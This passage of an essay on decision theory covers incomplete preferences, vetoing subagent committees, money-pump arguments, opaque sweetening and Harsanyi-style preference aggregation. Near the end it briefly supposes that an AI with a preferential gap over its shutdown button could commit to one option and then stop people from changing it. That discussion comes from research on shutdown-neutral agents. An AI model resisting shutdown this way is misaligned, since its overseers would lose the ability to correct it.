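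Neither theorem proves the conjecture, because both assume independence and continuity, while Wentworth wanted to start from the fact that a system can't be exploited. Someone would still have to show that a system that violates those axioms can be exploited. The theorems also concern a single fixed record of preferences, so they don't cover preferences that change with the chooser's history.

### Path dependence and hidden state

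Wentworth took gaps seriously mainly because some systems choose differently depending on how they reached their current position. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He handled this by treating New York after Washington and New York after Philadelphia as separate options. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, so the pair is a gap.

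Financial markets are his main example. Suppose a market has two traders, one who likes shares and one who likes gold. When the first trader holds most of the wealth, the market will trade gold for shares at prices where it would trade shares for gold if the second trader were richer. To an observer who sees only prices and total holdings, the market's preferences seem to change for no reason. The distribution of wealth is a hidden state that depends on past trades. The market has no preference between two distributions of the same total, because moving from one to the other makes one trader poorer, and that trader would refuse.

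Wentworth concludes that a market has no utility function, even though he regards markets as the best example of a system that nobody can exploit. His argument is informal. A reader and a colleague searched the economics literature and found no published proof as general as the claim.

Hidden states can also make the theory too easy to satisfy. With enough of them, even Mr. S., the professor in the money pump story, has no cycle, because being an assistant professor after three trades is a different option from being one at the start. Wentworth uses similar reasoning about a system that detects when it is cycling and stops. Its full state never repeats, because the part that detects cycles has changed.

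In answer to another question, he argues that external variables are those that someone could offer the system in a trade, while internal ones are parts of the machinery that makes the decision. A market's distribution of wealth is internal, even though anyone could in principle observe it, because it determines which trades the market accepts and the market can't choose it. The number of trades Mr. S. has made is not internal, since he would accept the next trade whatever the number was. This suggests that the account has content only where there is independent evidence of the hidden state, as there is in a market.

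### Vetoes without subagents

Several readers of the essay thought that the veto explained the agent's behaviour much more than the subagents did. One of them changed the pizza committee so that each member could sabotage the other. If the agent had pepperoni, the mushroom member would have it removed, leaving plain cheese. The members' tastes are the same as before, but the agent now moves from either single topping to none. A modeller who is free to choose how the subagents interact can produce almost any pattern of preferences, much as majority voting can under McGarvey's theorem.

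Wentworth agreed that the structure mattered more than the subagents, but added that it needn't look like a committee. In a market, each trader can refuse any trade that affects her own goods, and she doesn't care about anyone else's, which has the same effect as a unanimous vote. He thought the model predicts that, in people, each subagent usually has a veto over decisions that affect what it cares about. He found this a good description of how people respond when asked to trade one sacred value against another.

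Another worry was that the theorem proves too much, because it turns every chooser of this kind into a committee. Preferences often do not even identify the members. The three criteria in the original table leave every pair unranked, but so would two members with opposite rankings, such as x, y, z and z, y, x. The order dimension is therefore 2, although the chooser has three criteria. Because of the uniqueness result, preferences over lotteries narrow the possibilities, but they can't show whether the members exist. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes conditions under which a group whose members have different beliefs and must all agree chooses like a single Bewley chooser, so an observer who saw only the choices could not tell a panel of experts from one unsure person.

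Wentworth replied that having no cycles is a demanding condition that most possible systems fail. He also conjectured that evolution would favour real subagents inside the chooser. Altering one member of a vetoing committee gives another vetoing committee, which still has no cycles, whereas a small change to some other design could easily create one. This is a reason to expect evolution to favour designs that stay free of cycles, but not to expect those designs to have several members, because a chooser with a single utility function is a committee of one, and altering that function can't create a cycle either.

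The size of the committee is also a problem. One reader noted that the number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms in it, so an agent could need more subagents than there are atoms unless the order dimension grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. The number of subagents needed depends on the structure of the preferences. Ten toppings make 1,024 possible pizzas, and an agent that simply likes each topping needs ten subagents. With 512 toppings, the pizzas with exactly one topping and the pizzas missing exactly one also make 1,024 options, but the same kind of agent needs 512 subagents to choose among them.

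Another reader replied that people's preferences probably depend on a modest number of features, such as those they use to understand the world, which would keep the committee small. That seems right for someone comparing flats, but it would be hard to check from her choices alone. Even deciding whether three members are enough is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems.

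### Choosing when neither option is in hand

The rule of keeping the status quo covers every choice only if there is always a status quo. In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020), the status quo is a patient's current treatment, and a new treatment has to be clearly better to replace it. But one of Wentworth's readers asked what the pizza agent would do if it had neither topping and had to pick one. If it would pick pepperoni then, but refuse to swap mushroom for pepperoni a moment later, its choice would depend on exactly when it came to "have" the mushroom.

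Wentworth answered that the preferences leave this open and the agent's internal workings settle it. In his market example, if someone offers $5,000 for five Apple shares, any of the traders who own some can supply them, and the traders can divide the money in many ways. Economists add further assumptions, such as a single price for everyone, to narrow down the outcome. He expected most undecided choices in real systems to be hidden in this way, so that an outsider would notice the result only through its effect on later trades. That holds for markets, but someone who has to leave her flat and choose between two others faces an undecided choice that an outsider can see directly.

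She needs a second rule for the pairs that unanimity can't rank. She could, for example, compare the options' worst scores. Suppose one flat scores 1 and 3 on two criteria and another scores 3 and 2. Unanimity can't rank them, but their worst scores are 1 and 2, so she would take the second flat. Unlike unanimity, this rule requires the criteria to share a scale.

She can use this rule to fill only the gaps without bringing cycles back. Whenever she prefers one option to another, the preferred option's worst score is at least as high as the other's, so all the options in a cycle would have the same worst score. Every preference in the cycle would then have to come from unanimity, which never produces cycles.

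In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) proposes a similar two-stage procedure for a society that adds up its citizens' utilities but is unsure how much weight to give each citizen. The society prefers one policy to another if the first has a higher weighted total under every weighting in some range. Otherwise, it compares each policy's total under the weighting least favourable to that policy. A wider range leaves more pairs to the second stage, and if the range includes every possible weighting, the first stage amounts to requiring unanimity among the citizens.

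Someone choosing between flats would assign the weights to her criteria. In the original table, x has a higher weighted total than y whenever criterion 2 has less than a third of the total weight. If she is sure its weight is below a third, she can rank x above y without settling the exact weights, even though y scores higher on criterion 2.

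## Can a chooser with incomplete preferences be exploited?

Suppose someone has no preference between A, a small flat near work, and B, a large one an hour away. A+ is the small flat with £10 a month off the rent. She prefers A+ to A but still can't rank it against B. She holds a contract for A+, and a letting agent offers her B in exchange. She accepts, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B. He then offers her A in exchange for B, and she accepts again, since she doesn't prefer B to A. She now has the flat she started with, but pays £10 a month more for it.

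The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this kind of money pump in 1997. It works only on someone who will accept a swap without preferring what she gets. Wentworth's pizza committee would refuse the first swap, because it swaps only when it prefers the new option. But that policy can miss gains. If the committee holds A and could swap A for B and then B for A+, it refuses B and never reaches A+. Avoiding both exploitation and missed gains requires looking further ahead than the next swap.

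### Losses that preferences compel and losses they permit

Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the chooser to go along with it at every step, and non-forcing if at some step rationality only permits her to. The upfront pump against cyclic preferences is forcing because, given her preferences and what she foresees, she has only one acceptable reply to each offer.

The letting agent's swaps are non-forcing, meaning that the chooser could keep A+, or stop at B, without going against any preference. If she tossed a coin over each offer, she would have a 50% chance of keeping A+, a 25% chance of ending up with B, and a 25% chance of losing £10 a month. The agent takes a risk too, since he may just have traded a large flat for a small one. Gustafsson concedes that non-forcing pumps are implausible as schemes for exploiting people. Even so, her way of choosing is flawed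 because it gives her a one-in-four chance of paying for nothing.

### Remembering what one turned down

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a simple defence: never choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Someone who gives up A+ for B may keep B but may not swap it for A. Since she doesn't prefer A to B, following the rule doesn't require her to act against her preferences.

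Thornley argued that the rule never requires a chooser to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turns down X and must then choose between Y and Z. The rule would make her act against a preference only if she preferred Y to Z and the rule excluded Y because she preferred X to Y. By transitivity, she would also prefer X to Z, so both remaining options would be worse than X. Had she foreseen this, she would have taken X.

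The rule can fail if the chooser lacks foresight. Suppose she gives up A+ for B, the owner of B unexpectedly pulls out, and she has to choose between A and a version of A that costs even more. Both are worse than the A+ she gave up, so the rule, read literally, forbids both.

Thornley's wider target was a claim common in writing on AI safety. According to this claim, "coherence theorems" prove that an agent will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in one respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Thornley went through the theorems that writers cite and concluded that none of them proves this:

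- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that an expected utility function can represent, but has nothing to do with dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that are certain to lose money, constrain an agent's beliefs and not its preferences.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

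Money-pump arguments are relevant to whether preferences should be complete, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses, including that it won't follow a rule like Thornley's.

### Suzumura consistency and Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed a more general rule that copes with uncertainty and does not need transitivity. It needs only Suzumura consistency, a condition that the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if

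x₁ ≽ x₂, x₂ ≽ x₃, …, xₙ₋₁ ≽ xₙ together imply that xₙ ≻ x₁ is false.

Preferences are Suzumura-consistent when no loop of weak preferences contains a strict one. Acyclicity is weaker, because it excludes only loops in which every preference is strict. Suzumura-consistent preferences are exactly those that can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking, and if they are complete, they are transitive.

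*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) describes a teacher who knows only a range for each pupil's score and treats two pupils as level in a subject if their ranges overlap.

| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and about equal to him in English, so the teacher ranks her higher. Bob and Carol are each better in one subject, so she ranks them equal. Ann's and Carol's results overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, while Suzumura consistency requires only that she not rank Carol above Ann. Bradley's labels are debatable, since two pupils who are each better in one subject seem closer to incomparable than equal.

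For such preferences Bradley proposes a rule called Strong Maximality. The chooser eliminates every option that is worse than another available one, then anything tied with an eliminated option, and so on until she can eliminate nothing more. Here she eliminates Bob because Ann is better, and then Carol because Carol ties with Bob. Bradley proved that, for finite sets, the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. If they are transitive, as a unanimous committee's are, the rule eliminates only the options that are worse than another available one.

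Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans, which specify what to do at every later choice. At any point, the chooser may follow a plan if:

1. it survives Strong Maximality among the plans still available, and
2. no other surviving plan was more choiceworthy earlier.

After she has swapped A+ for B, keeping B and taking A both meet the first condition. But A+ was available at the start, which ruled out any plan ending in A but not the plan ending in B, so the second condition requires her to keep B. Because the second condition only decides between plans that are acceptable anyway, it never makes her act against a preference. The rule also works when the owner pulls out. Of the two versions of A that remain, only the cheaper one meets the first condition, so she takes it.

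Strong Maximality can also help someone with intransitive preferences. With a quota of 4 out of 5 criteria, a chooser may prefer x to y and y to z but have a preferential gap between x and z. If she considers one swap at a time, she might trade x for z, since she prefers neither, and then z for y, ending up with y, which she likes less than x. If she plans ahead using Strong Maximality, she rules out y and z and keeps x.

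### What the theorems cover

Petersen calls a chooser invulnerable if no pump, forcing or non-forcing, can make her accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. His results depend on how she looks ahead. He assumes Suzumura consistency, precise probabilities and a finite number of plans throughout.

| Type of chooser | Rule | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: considers each choice alone | Strong Maximality | no forcing pump works | certainty |
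| Naive: picks a plan, and reconsiders at every step | Dynamic Strong Maximality | invulnerable | certainty, or uncertainty with the restriction below |
| Sophisticated: reasons backwards from later choices | Dynamic Strong Maximality | invulnerable | certainty or uncertainty |
| Resolute: picks a plan and sticks to it | acceptable plan at the start | invulnerable | certainty or uncertainty |

For the naive chooser, the probability of an event must not depend on what she plans to do after it, and her preferences must stay the same. The restriction on probabilities also applies to naive choosers with complete preferences.

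The sophisticated chooser has a different difficulty, because she can't tell from a preferential gap what she will choose later. Petersen borrows a splitting procedure from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the chooser solves the decision problem once for each possible later choice and compares the solutions. If she would later swap B for A, she should keep A+. If she would keep B, then A+ and B are both acceptable. She avoids A in both cases. Petersen shows that Strong Maximality with splitting is not always enough, because comparing options at one step can mean overlooking a better option elsewhere. Adding the condition about earlier plans makes it sufficient.

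He gives no formal derivation for the resolute chooser, since she never carries out a plan that was worse at the outset. But she may have to act against a preference she has later, which Dynamic Strong Maximality never requires of the other choosers.

### A forcing pump against gaps

Gustafsson argues that a choice should depend only on what the chooser can still get. Once the chooser holds B, the loss of A+ is a sunk cost. She doesn't prefer B to A, so on this view nothing is wrong with taking A.

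He argues that her mistake is giving up A+. Making both swaps is irrational, because she ends up with A when she could have kept A+, which she prefers. If nothing is wrong with her preferences, at least one of the swaps must be irrational, and it can't be the swap of B for A. The rationality of a choice also can't depend on what she will do later, so giving up A+ for B is irrational even if she would have kept B.

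This reasoning supports a rule of caution: don't refuse an option if refusing could lead to something worse and couldn't lead to anything better. The rule would protect her from the letting agent's two swaps, but Gustafsson uses it to build a forcing pump. Suppose again that she holds A+, and write A− for the small flat at £10 a month more than A, and B− for the large flat at £10 a month more than B. None of these changes closes the gap between the two flats. The agent makes her four offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

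1. A, which amounts to paying £10 a month to keep her flat
2. A−
3. B
4. B−

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps A+. Reasoning backwards, she sees that at the fourth offer she might take B− or keep A+. Refusing B at the third offer could therefore leave her with B−, which is worse than B, or with A+, which is no better, so if she is cautious she takes B. At the second offer she would be choosing between A− and B, and might take either. Refusing A at the first offer could therefore leave her with A−, which is worse than A, or with B, which is no better. She therefore accepts A, which leaves her £10 a month worse off than if she had kept A+.

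Thornley's rule blocks this pump. She won't take B− after refusing B, or A− after refusing A. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A+, which is better than A, or to B, which is no worse, so she refuses it and pays nothing.

### Should the past matter?

A drawback of this defence is that two people with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently. At the fourth offer, someone who has turned down B must keep A+, while someone who never had the chance to take B may take B−. Gustafsson considers a similar policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to deviate. He accepts that this policy would block the pump if rationality required people to follow it, but he sees no reason why rationality should require that. The plan to finish with B− looked bad at the start only because B was available, and B is no longer available by the fourth offer.

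He is right that her present preferences don't favour A+ over B−, but they don't favour B− either, so she has to decide some other way. If she knows that she will decide based on what she has already refused, she has no reason to fear ending up with B− or to pay £10 a month to avoid it. Gustafsson replies that his argument for caution makes no assumption about what she expects to do. That makes the argument harder to accept, because it requires her to guard against a choice she is certain she won't make.

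Caution doesn't always prevent losses, either. Suppose one agent offers her a choice of A or B+, the large flat with £10 a month off, and another offers A+ or B. She can visit only one. Whichever she visits, she may take a flat that the other agent had more cheaply, and she can't use caution to decide which agent to avoid. If she counts the other agent's flats as options she has turned down, she will take B+ from the first agent or A+ from the second.

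Gustafsson and Thornley disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks whether capable artificial agents must end up with complete preferences. An agent can follow a rule that keeps it from losing money even if rationality doesn't require the rule. But to follow it, the agent has to remember what it has turned down, and an observer who doesn't know that history will find some of the agent's choices hard to predict.

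### Opaque sweetening

Preference gaps raise a further difficulty when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a fair coin decides which flat the chooser gets, and she can sign either of two contracts.

| Contract | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Discount | B+ | A+ |

Both contracts give her an even chance of each flat, but the rent is £10 lower under the discount contract, which seems a good reason to prefer it. Yet however the coin lands, she won't prefer the flat she gets under the discount contract to the one she would have had under the plain contract, because there is a gap between B+ and A (heads) and between A+ and B (tails). Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, and the puzzle goes back to Hare's 2010 paper.

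Stochastic Dominance and Statewise Maximality conflict here. Under Stochastic Dominance, she must prefer a gamble that gives her the same chances of better outcomes. Under Statewise Maximality, she need not prefer a gamble if she wouldn't prefer its outcome in any state of the world. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, and Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend Stochastic Dominance.

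A unanimous committee of expected utility maximisers also satisfies Stochastic Dominance in this case. Suppose one member assigns A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 1, the other assigns the reverse, and both value the discount at 0.1. Each member's expected utility is 2 for the plain contract and 2.1 for the discount contract, so both prefer the discount contract, although they will disagree about the flats once the coin has landed.

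A chooser who compares the contracts only state by state could lose money. She might swap the discount contract for the plain one, because she has a gap on both heads and tails. For the same reason, she might then swap the plain contract for one that gives B on heads and A on tails. She would then have the same flat in each state as under the discount contract, but at a higher rent. This is the letting agent's pump with contracts in place of flats, and it is also non-forcing.

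The main argument for Statewise Maximality is that she already knows what she would think with full information. She would not prefer the discount contract's outcome, so she may as well not prefer the contract now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that deferring to her fully informed preferences in this way is not reliable. Suppose one contract gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. She knows she won't be indifferent once the coin has landed, but she should be indifferent now.

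Their own argument introduces C, a flat worse than both A and B in every respect. Since there is no gap between A and C, she should not care which of them goes with heads and which with tails. The same holds for B and C. They then compare four gambles on the roll of a die:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | C | B | A |
| G₃ | B | C | A |
| G₄ | B | A | C |

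Each step from G₁ to G₄ swaps C with one of the other flats and leaves the remaining state unchanged. She should be indifferent at every step and so, by transitivity, between G₁ and G₄. Both give C on a 5 or 6, so that state can't affect the comparison, and they differ only in which of the other two states gives A and which gives B. She should therefore also be indifferent between the plain contract and a reversed contract that gives B on heads and A on tails. The discount contract beats the reversed contract however the coin lands.

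The argument relies on transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets a chooser ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. It gives a chooser with incomplete preferences good reason to prefer the discount. It doesn't show that incomplete preferences are reasonable, and Francis and Gustafsson doubt that they are.

### How gaps can turn into a cycle

Comparing state by state becomes more dangerous if the chooser treats each gap as neutral and lets the other states decide. Francis and Gustafsson show this with three gambles, again on the roll of a die:

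| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | A+ | B | A |
| G | A | A+ | B |
| H | B | A | A+ |

F gives a better outcome than G on a 1 or 2, and the other states are gaps, so she prefers F to G. In the same way, she prefers G to H and H to F. Her preferences form a cycle that a forcing pump can exploit, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same flats. The cycle has the same cause as in committees whose members have incomplete preferences, where abstentions must count as vetoes to keep the result transitive. Counting each gap as a veto would remove her cycle, but it would also leave her with no preference for the discount contract.

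Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that a plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if it never lets a chooser prefer an option that can't turn out better than the alternative.

### Can the same rules protect a cyclic chooser?

In the upfront pump against the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x, the chooser holds x, and the trader offers x−, then y, then z. If she follows Thornley's rule, she won't take z after turning down y, because she prefers y to z. She can foresee that refusing y will leave her with x, which she prefers to y, so she refuses both x− and y and keeps x without paying.

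The rule protects her, but at the last offer she keeps x even though she prefers z. For a chooser with incomplete preferences who meets Thornley's conditions, the rule only settles choices that her preferences leave open, but here it overrides a preference. Gustafsson points out that the milder policy of sticking to a plan unless she prefers to deviate doesn't help, because she does prefer to deviate at the last offer. Petersen's rule can't guide her initial choice, because each of x, y and z is worse than one of the others and Strong Maximality therefore eliminates every plan.

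The arguments against cycles also need fewer assumptions than those against gaps. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that earlier pumps required a chooser to trust her future rationality even after she had acted irrationally. The upfront pump doesn't require this trust, because the dealing ends when she accepts the offer she has most reason to accept. The forcing pump against gaps also needs the rule of caution and a gap that survives small changes to either option.

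Gustafsson's further arguments for full transitivity and for the other axioms of expected utility theory assume that preferences are complete. As Thornley observed, they therefore don't apply to a chooser who can leave her preferences incomplete without loss. The argument against cyclic preferences doesn't assume completeness, so it still applies to her.

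## Would inner voters strike deals that complete their preferences?

A committee that nobody can exploit may still miss a deal that every member would welcome. In 2019 Wentworth saw nothing wrong with his pizza committee, which keeps whatever topping it has when its members disagree. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares later persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts between the members. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that members with vetoes have reason to sign a contract that fills the gaps in the committee's preferences, and that the committee would then act like a single chooser with a utility function.

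### The pizza contract

Two members, John and David, share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to replace their pizza, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up that veto, they would sometimes trade mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni.

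This could be a bad bargain for David if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni came up much more often than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomise the contract. As soon as John and David sign, a random draw determines whether each gives up his veto. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before.

Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the four pizzas they don't have. The table shows their chances, out of 64, of ending up with each pizza.

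| Final pizza | No contract | Both give up their vetoes | John gives up his, David has a 2/3 chance of giving up his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

If both give up their vetoes for certain, John gains seven times as much expected utility as David. Under the randomised contract they gain equally, because its only overall effect is to shift a 3/64 probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Both would welcome that change, however strongly they felt about anchovy.

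Yet the contract never replaces mushroom with pepperoni, whatever the sequence of offers. Whenever it changes the final pizza, the switch is to or from anchovy, and the committee has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. The contract improves only the overall probabilities, as the discount contract for flats does, so a single chooser with the same gaps is required to want it only if she accepts Stochastic Dominance.

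### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the chooser prefers some option B to another option A but has no preference between either of them and a third option C. The sweetening test checks for this pattern. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

They argue that a chooser with strongly incomplete preferences can always gain from a randomised contract that makes B more likely and A less likely. If her preferences are not strongly incomplete, any remaining gaps can count as ties. She can then group options between which she has no preference and number the groups in order of preference, which gives her a utility function. Only such preferences are stable, because any others give her a reason to sign another contract. John and David reach stable preferences whatever the draw. If David keeps his veto, their only gap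 is between pepperoni and anchovy, which both rank above mushroom and below sausage.

The sorting step also requires transitive preferences. A committee that decides by 4 out of 5 votes can have intransitive preferences that are not strongly incomplete, and no utility function fits them. The argument therefore works for unanimous committees, whose preferences are always transitive, but not for every committee with incomplete preferences.

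It also depends on several assumptions about how the members deal with one another:

- The contract is binding. Once they have an anchovy pizza, David would rather keep his veto.
- The members agree about which offers are likely. Otherwise there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they could bet on their disagreement.
- The relevant offers have some chance of arriving. If nobody ever offers pepperoni to a committee with anchovy, David's promise is worth nothing to John.
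- The members look ahead when they sign but not when they trade. They judge each offer only by whether they like the new pizza more, yet they sign the contract for the sake of later offers.

Wentworth and Lorell admit that the last combination is odd, but suggest that it fits a short-sighted trader whose preferences come from a far-sighted designer, or from evolution. Members who looked ahead throughout might accept a mushroom pizza because vegetarians were likely to offer sausage for it. The mushroom pizza would lose value as the time left to trade ran out, so the contract would have to set a policy for changing circumstances instead of a fixed ranking.

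The argument also applies to markets, where the traders are the members. If a market doesn't already act like a single utility maximiser, someone could arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains. Wentworth and Lorell ask why economists who deny that markets behave this way aren't already rich. One possible answer is that such contracts cost more to negotiate and enforce than they are worth.

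### Foresight instead of a contract

Thornley replied that a chooser who looks ahead doesn't need to change her preferences. If she has mushroom and knows that pepperoni will be available to anyone with anchovy, she can accept anchovy and then swap it for pepperoni. Wentworth objected that real choosers rarely know which offers will come. Thornley answered that she can treat anchovy as a gamble that might lead to pepperoni, and compare it with keeping mushroom. If she is unaware that pepperoni might come up, the possibility can't give her a reason to sign a contract either.

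The remaining case has a far-sighted designer and a short-sighted chooser. Thornley pointed out that the designer might want the chooser's preferences to have gaps. He had proposed using such gaps to build AI systems that neither seek nor resist being shut down. Wentworth noticed that in Thornley's examples the chooser never does better by keeping her gaps than by filling them. He suspected that the examples were too small, with many possible trades assigned zero probability.

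If John and David looked ahead and compared whole plans, their committee would reject its original policy, because both members prefer the plan in which each gives up his veto. It still couldn't rank several of the remaining plans. For example, if only John gives up his veto, David does better and John does worse than if both give up theirs. But once the committee had picked a plan, it might trade just as a committee with a contract would.

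### Trammelling

Petersen uses the term "trammelling" for the worry that someone who follows his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, will gradually come to act as if her preferences were complete. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* he argues that this doesn't happen if she knows which choices lie ahead. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and they lie in different directions. Once it starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the direction arbitrarily.

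He also proves results for choosers who discover further choices along the way, when chance plays no part. There is no trammelling if the new choices involve only options the chooser already knew about, but new options can cause some. In the letting agent example, an extended version of Petersen's rule makes the chooser keep the large flat, B, even if she gave up A+ before learning that A would be on offer.

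This is limited if the options fall into separate classes, such as small and large flats, and she can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. However many choices she faces, she can always choose freely between at least as many options as there are classes, in this case the best small flat and the best large one.

Many unanimous committees don't meet this condition. John and David's committee can compare sausage with both mushroom and anchovy, so all three would have to be in the same class, but it can't compare mushroom with anchovy. Any option that everyone ranks first or last causes the same problem whenever there are two others that the committee can't compare. Petersen's bound therefore has little bearing on the committee that Wentworth and Lorell had in mind.

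Wentworth objected that Petersen had moved all the trammelling to the start. The chooser picks one of several acceptable plans, then acts as if she had complete preferences that fit it. An AI system with a preferential gap between having its shutdown button pressed and not pressed could choose one at the outset and then stop people from changing it. Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to prevent this, and noted that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements.

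But he denied that choosing a plan reveals complete preferences. Someone who picks B over A+ today might pick A+ another time, and a small improvement to either might not determine which she picks. This matters for predicting her choices across many separate problems. Within one long plan, Wentworth's description predicts her behaviour just as well, and an observer who sees only that plan may never discover that her preferences are incomplete.

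### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 which complete preferences a committee can adopt if it respects unanimity. Suppose that each member maximises expected utility and so does the committee, and that whenever every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the committee does too. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

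where no weight θᵢ is negative and γ is a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which prompted a series of later proofs.

If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, the committee must be indifferent between them, so its own expected utility depends only on theirs. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages each member's expected utility and also averages the committee's. The committee's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form always preserve averages.

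Suppose David's weight is w and John's is 1 − w. If w is between 1/3 and 2/3, the weighted sum ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as the committee does when both give up their vetoes. At exactly 2/3, pepperoni and anchovy tie, so David's veto does not change the sum. The randomised contract therefore maximises the sum at that weight, which counts David twice as much as John. When they bargain over the probabilities, they are in effect bargaining over the weights.

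*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the same theorem can describe one person's competing interests. The weights on those interests must then stay the same in every situation.

Harsanyi assumed that the committee's preferences were complete, so his theorem gives it no reason to fill gaps in them. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon 2015) shows that the committee can keep a set of weightings and rank one option at least as high as another only when it ranks at least as high on every weighting, as in the first stage of Danan's two-stage procedure. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas 2019) extends Harsanyi's result to infinite populations and to preferences that are neither complete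 nor continuous. The committee can therefore respect unanimity and still have gaps in its preferences, and the case for filling them rests on the gains from a contract.

### Members with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. In one state of the world Ann gains 30 and Bob loses 70, and in the other their payoffs are reversed. If each is 80 per cent sure of the state that suits them, each expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, and both favour the reform. But their average utility falls by 20 in either state, so a committee that weights them equally would reject the reform whatever it believed. Economists call this spurious unanimity, because Ann and Bob disagree about both the facts and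 the goals.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that the problem is general. They considered groups that combine their members' beliefs separately from their values and adopt any belief that all members share. Such a group can avoid decisions that every member would want to change only if it takes its beliefs from a single member. Mongin reached similarly dictatorial conclusions from Leonard Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty and fairly weak unanimity conditions.

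One solution is to respect unanimity only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that, under a condition of this kind, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs. But when beliefs are averaged, the result can depend on whether the members update on new evidence before or after averaging. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds that to update consistently, a group must combine beliefs geometrically, by raising each member's probability to a power set by that member's weight, multiplying these together and rescaling the result.

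*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) drops the fixed weights instead. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If they agree beforehand that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it.

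No robot with fixed weights can give both of them 27. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is below 1/3, Bob gets it all, and in between they share it. Critch and Russell prove that the best policies must instead multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. The same rule appears in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes the ratio of their weights to 0.9 to 0.1 in Alice's favour, and she gets it all. If they have the same beliefs, the ratio never changes, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

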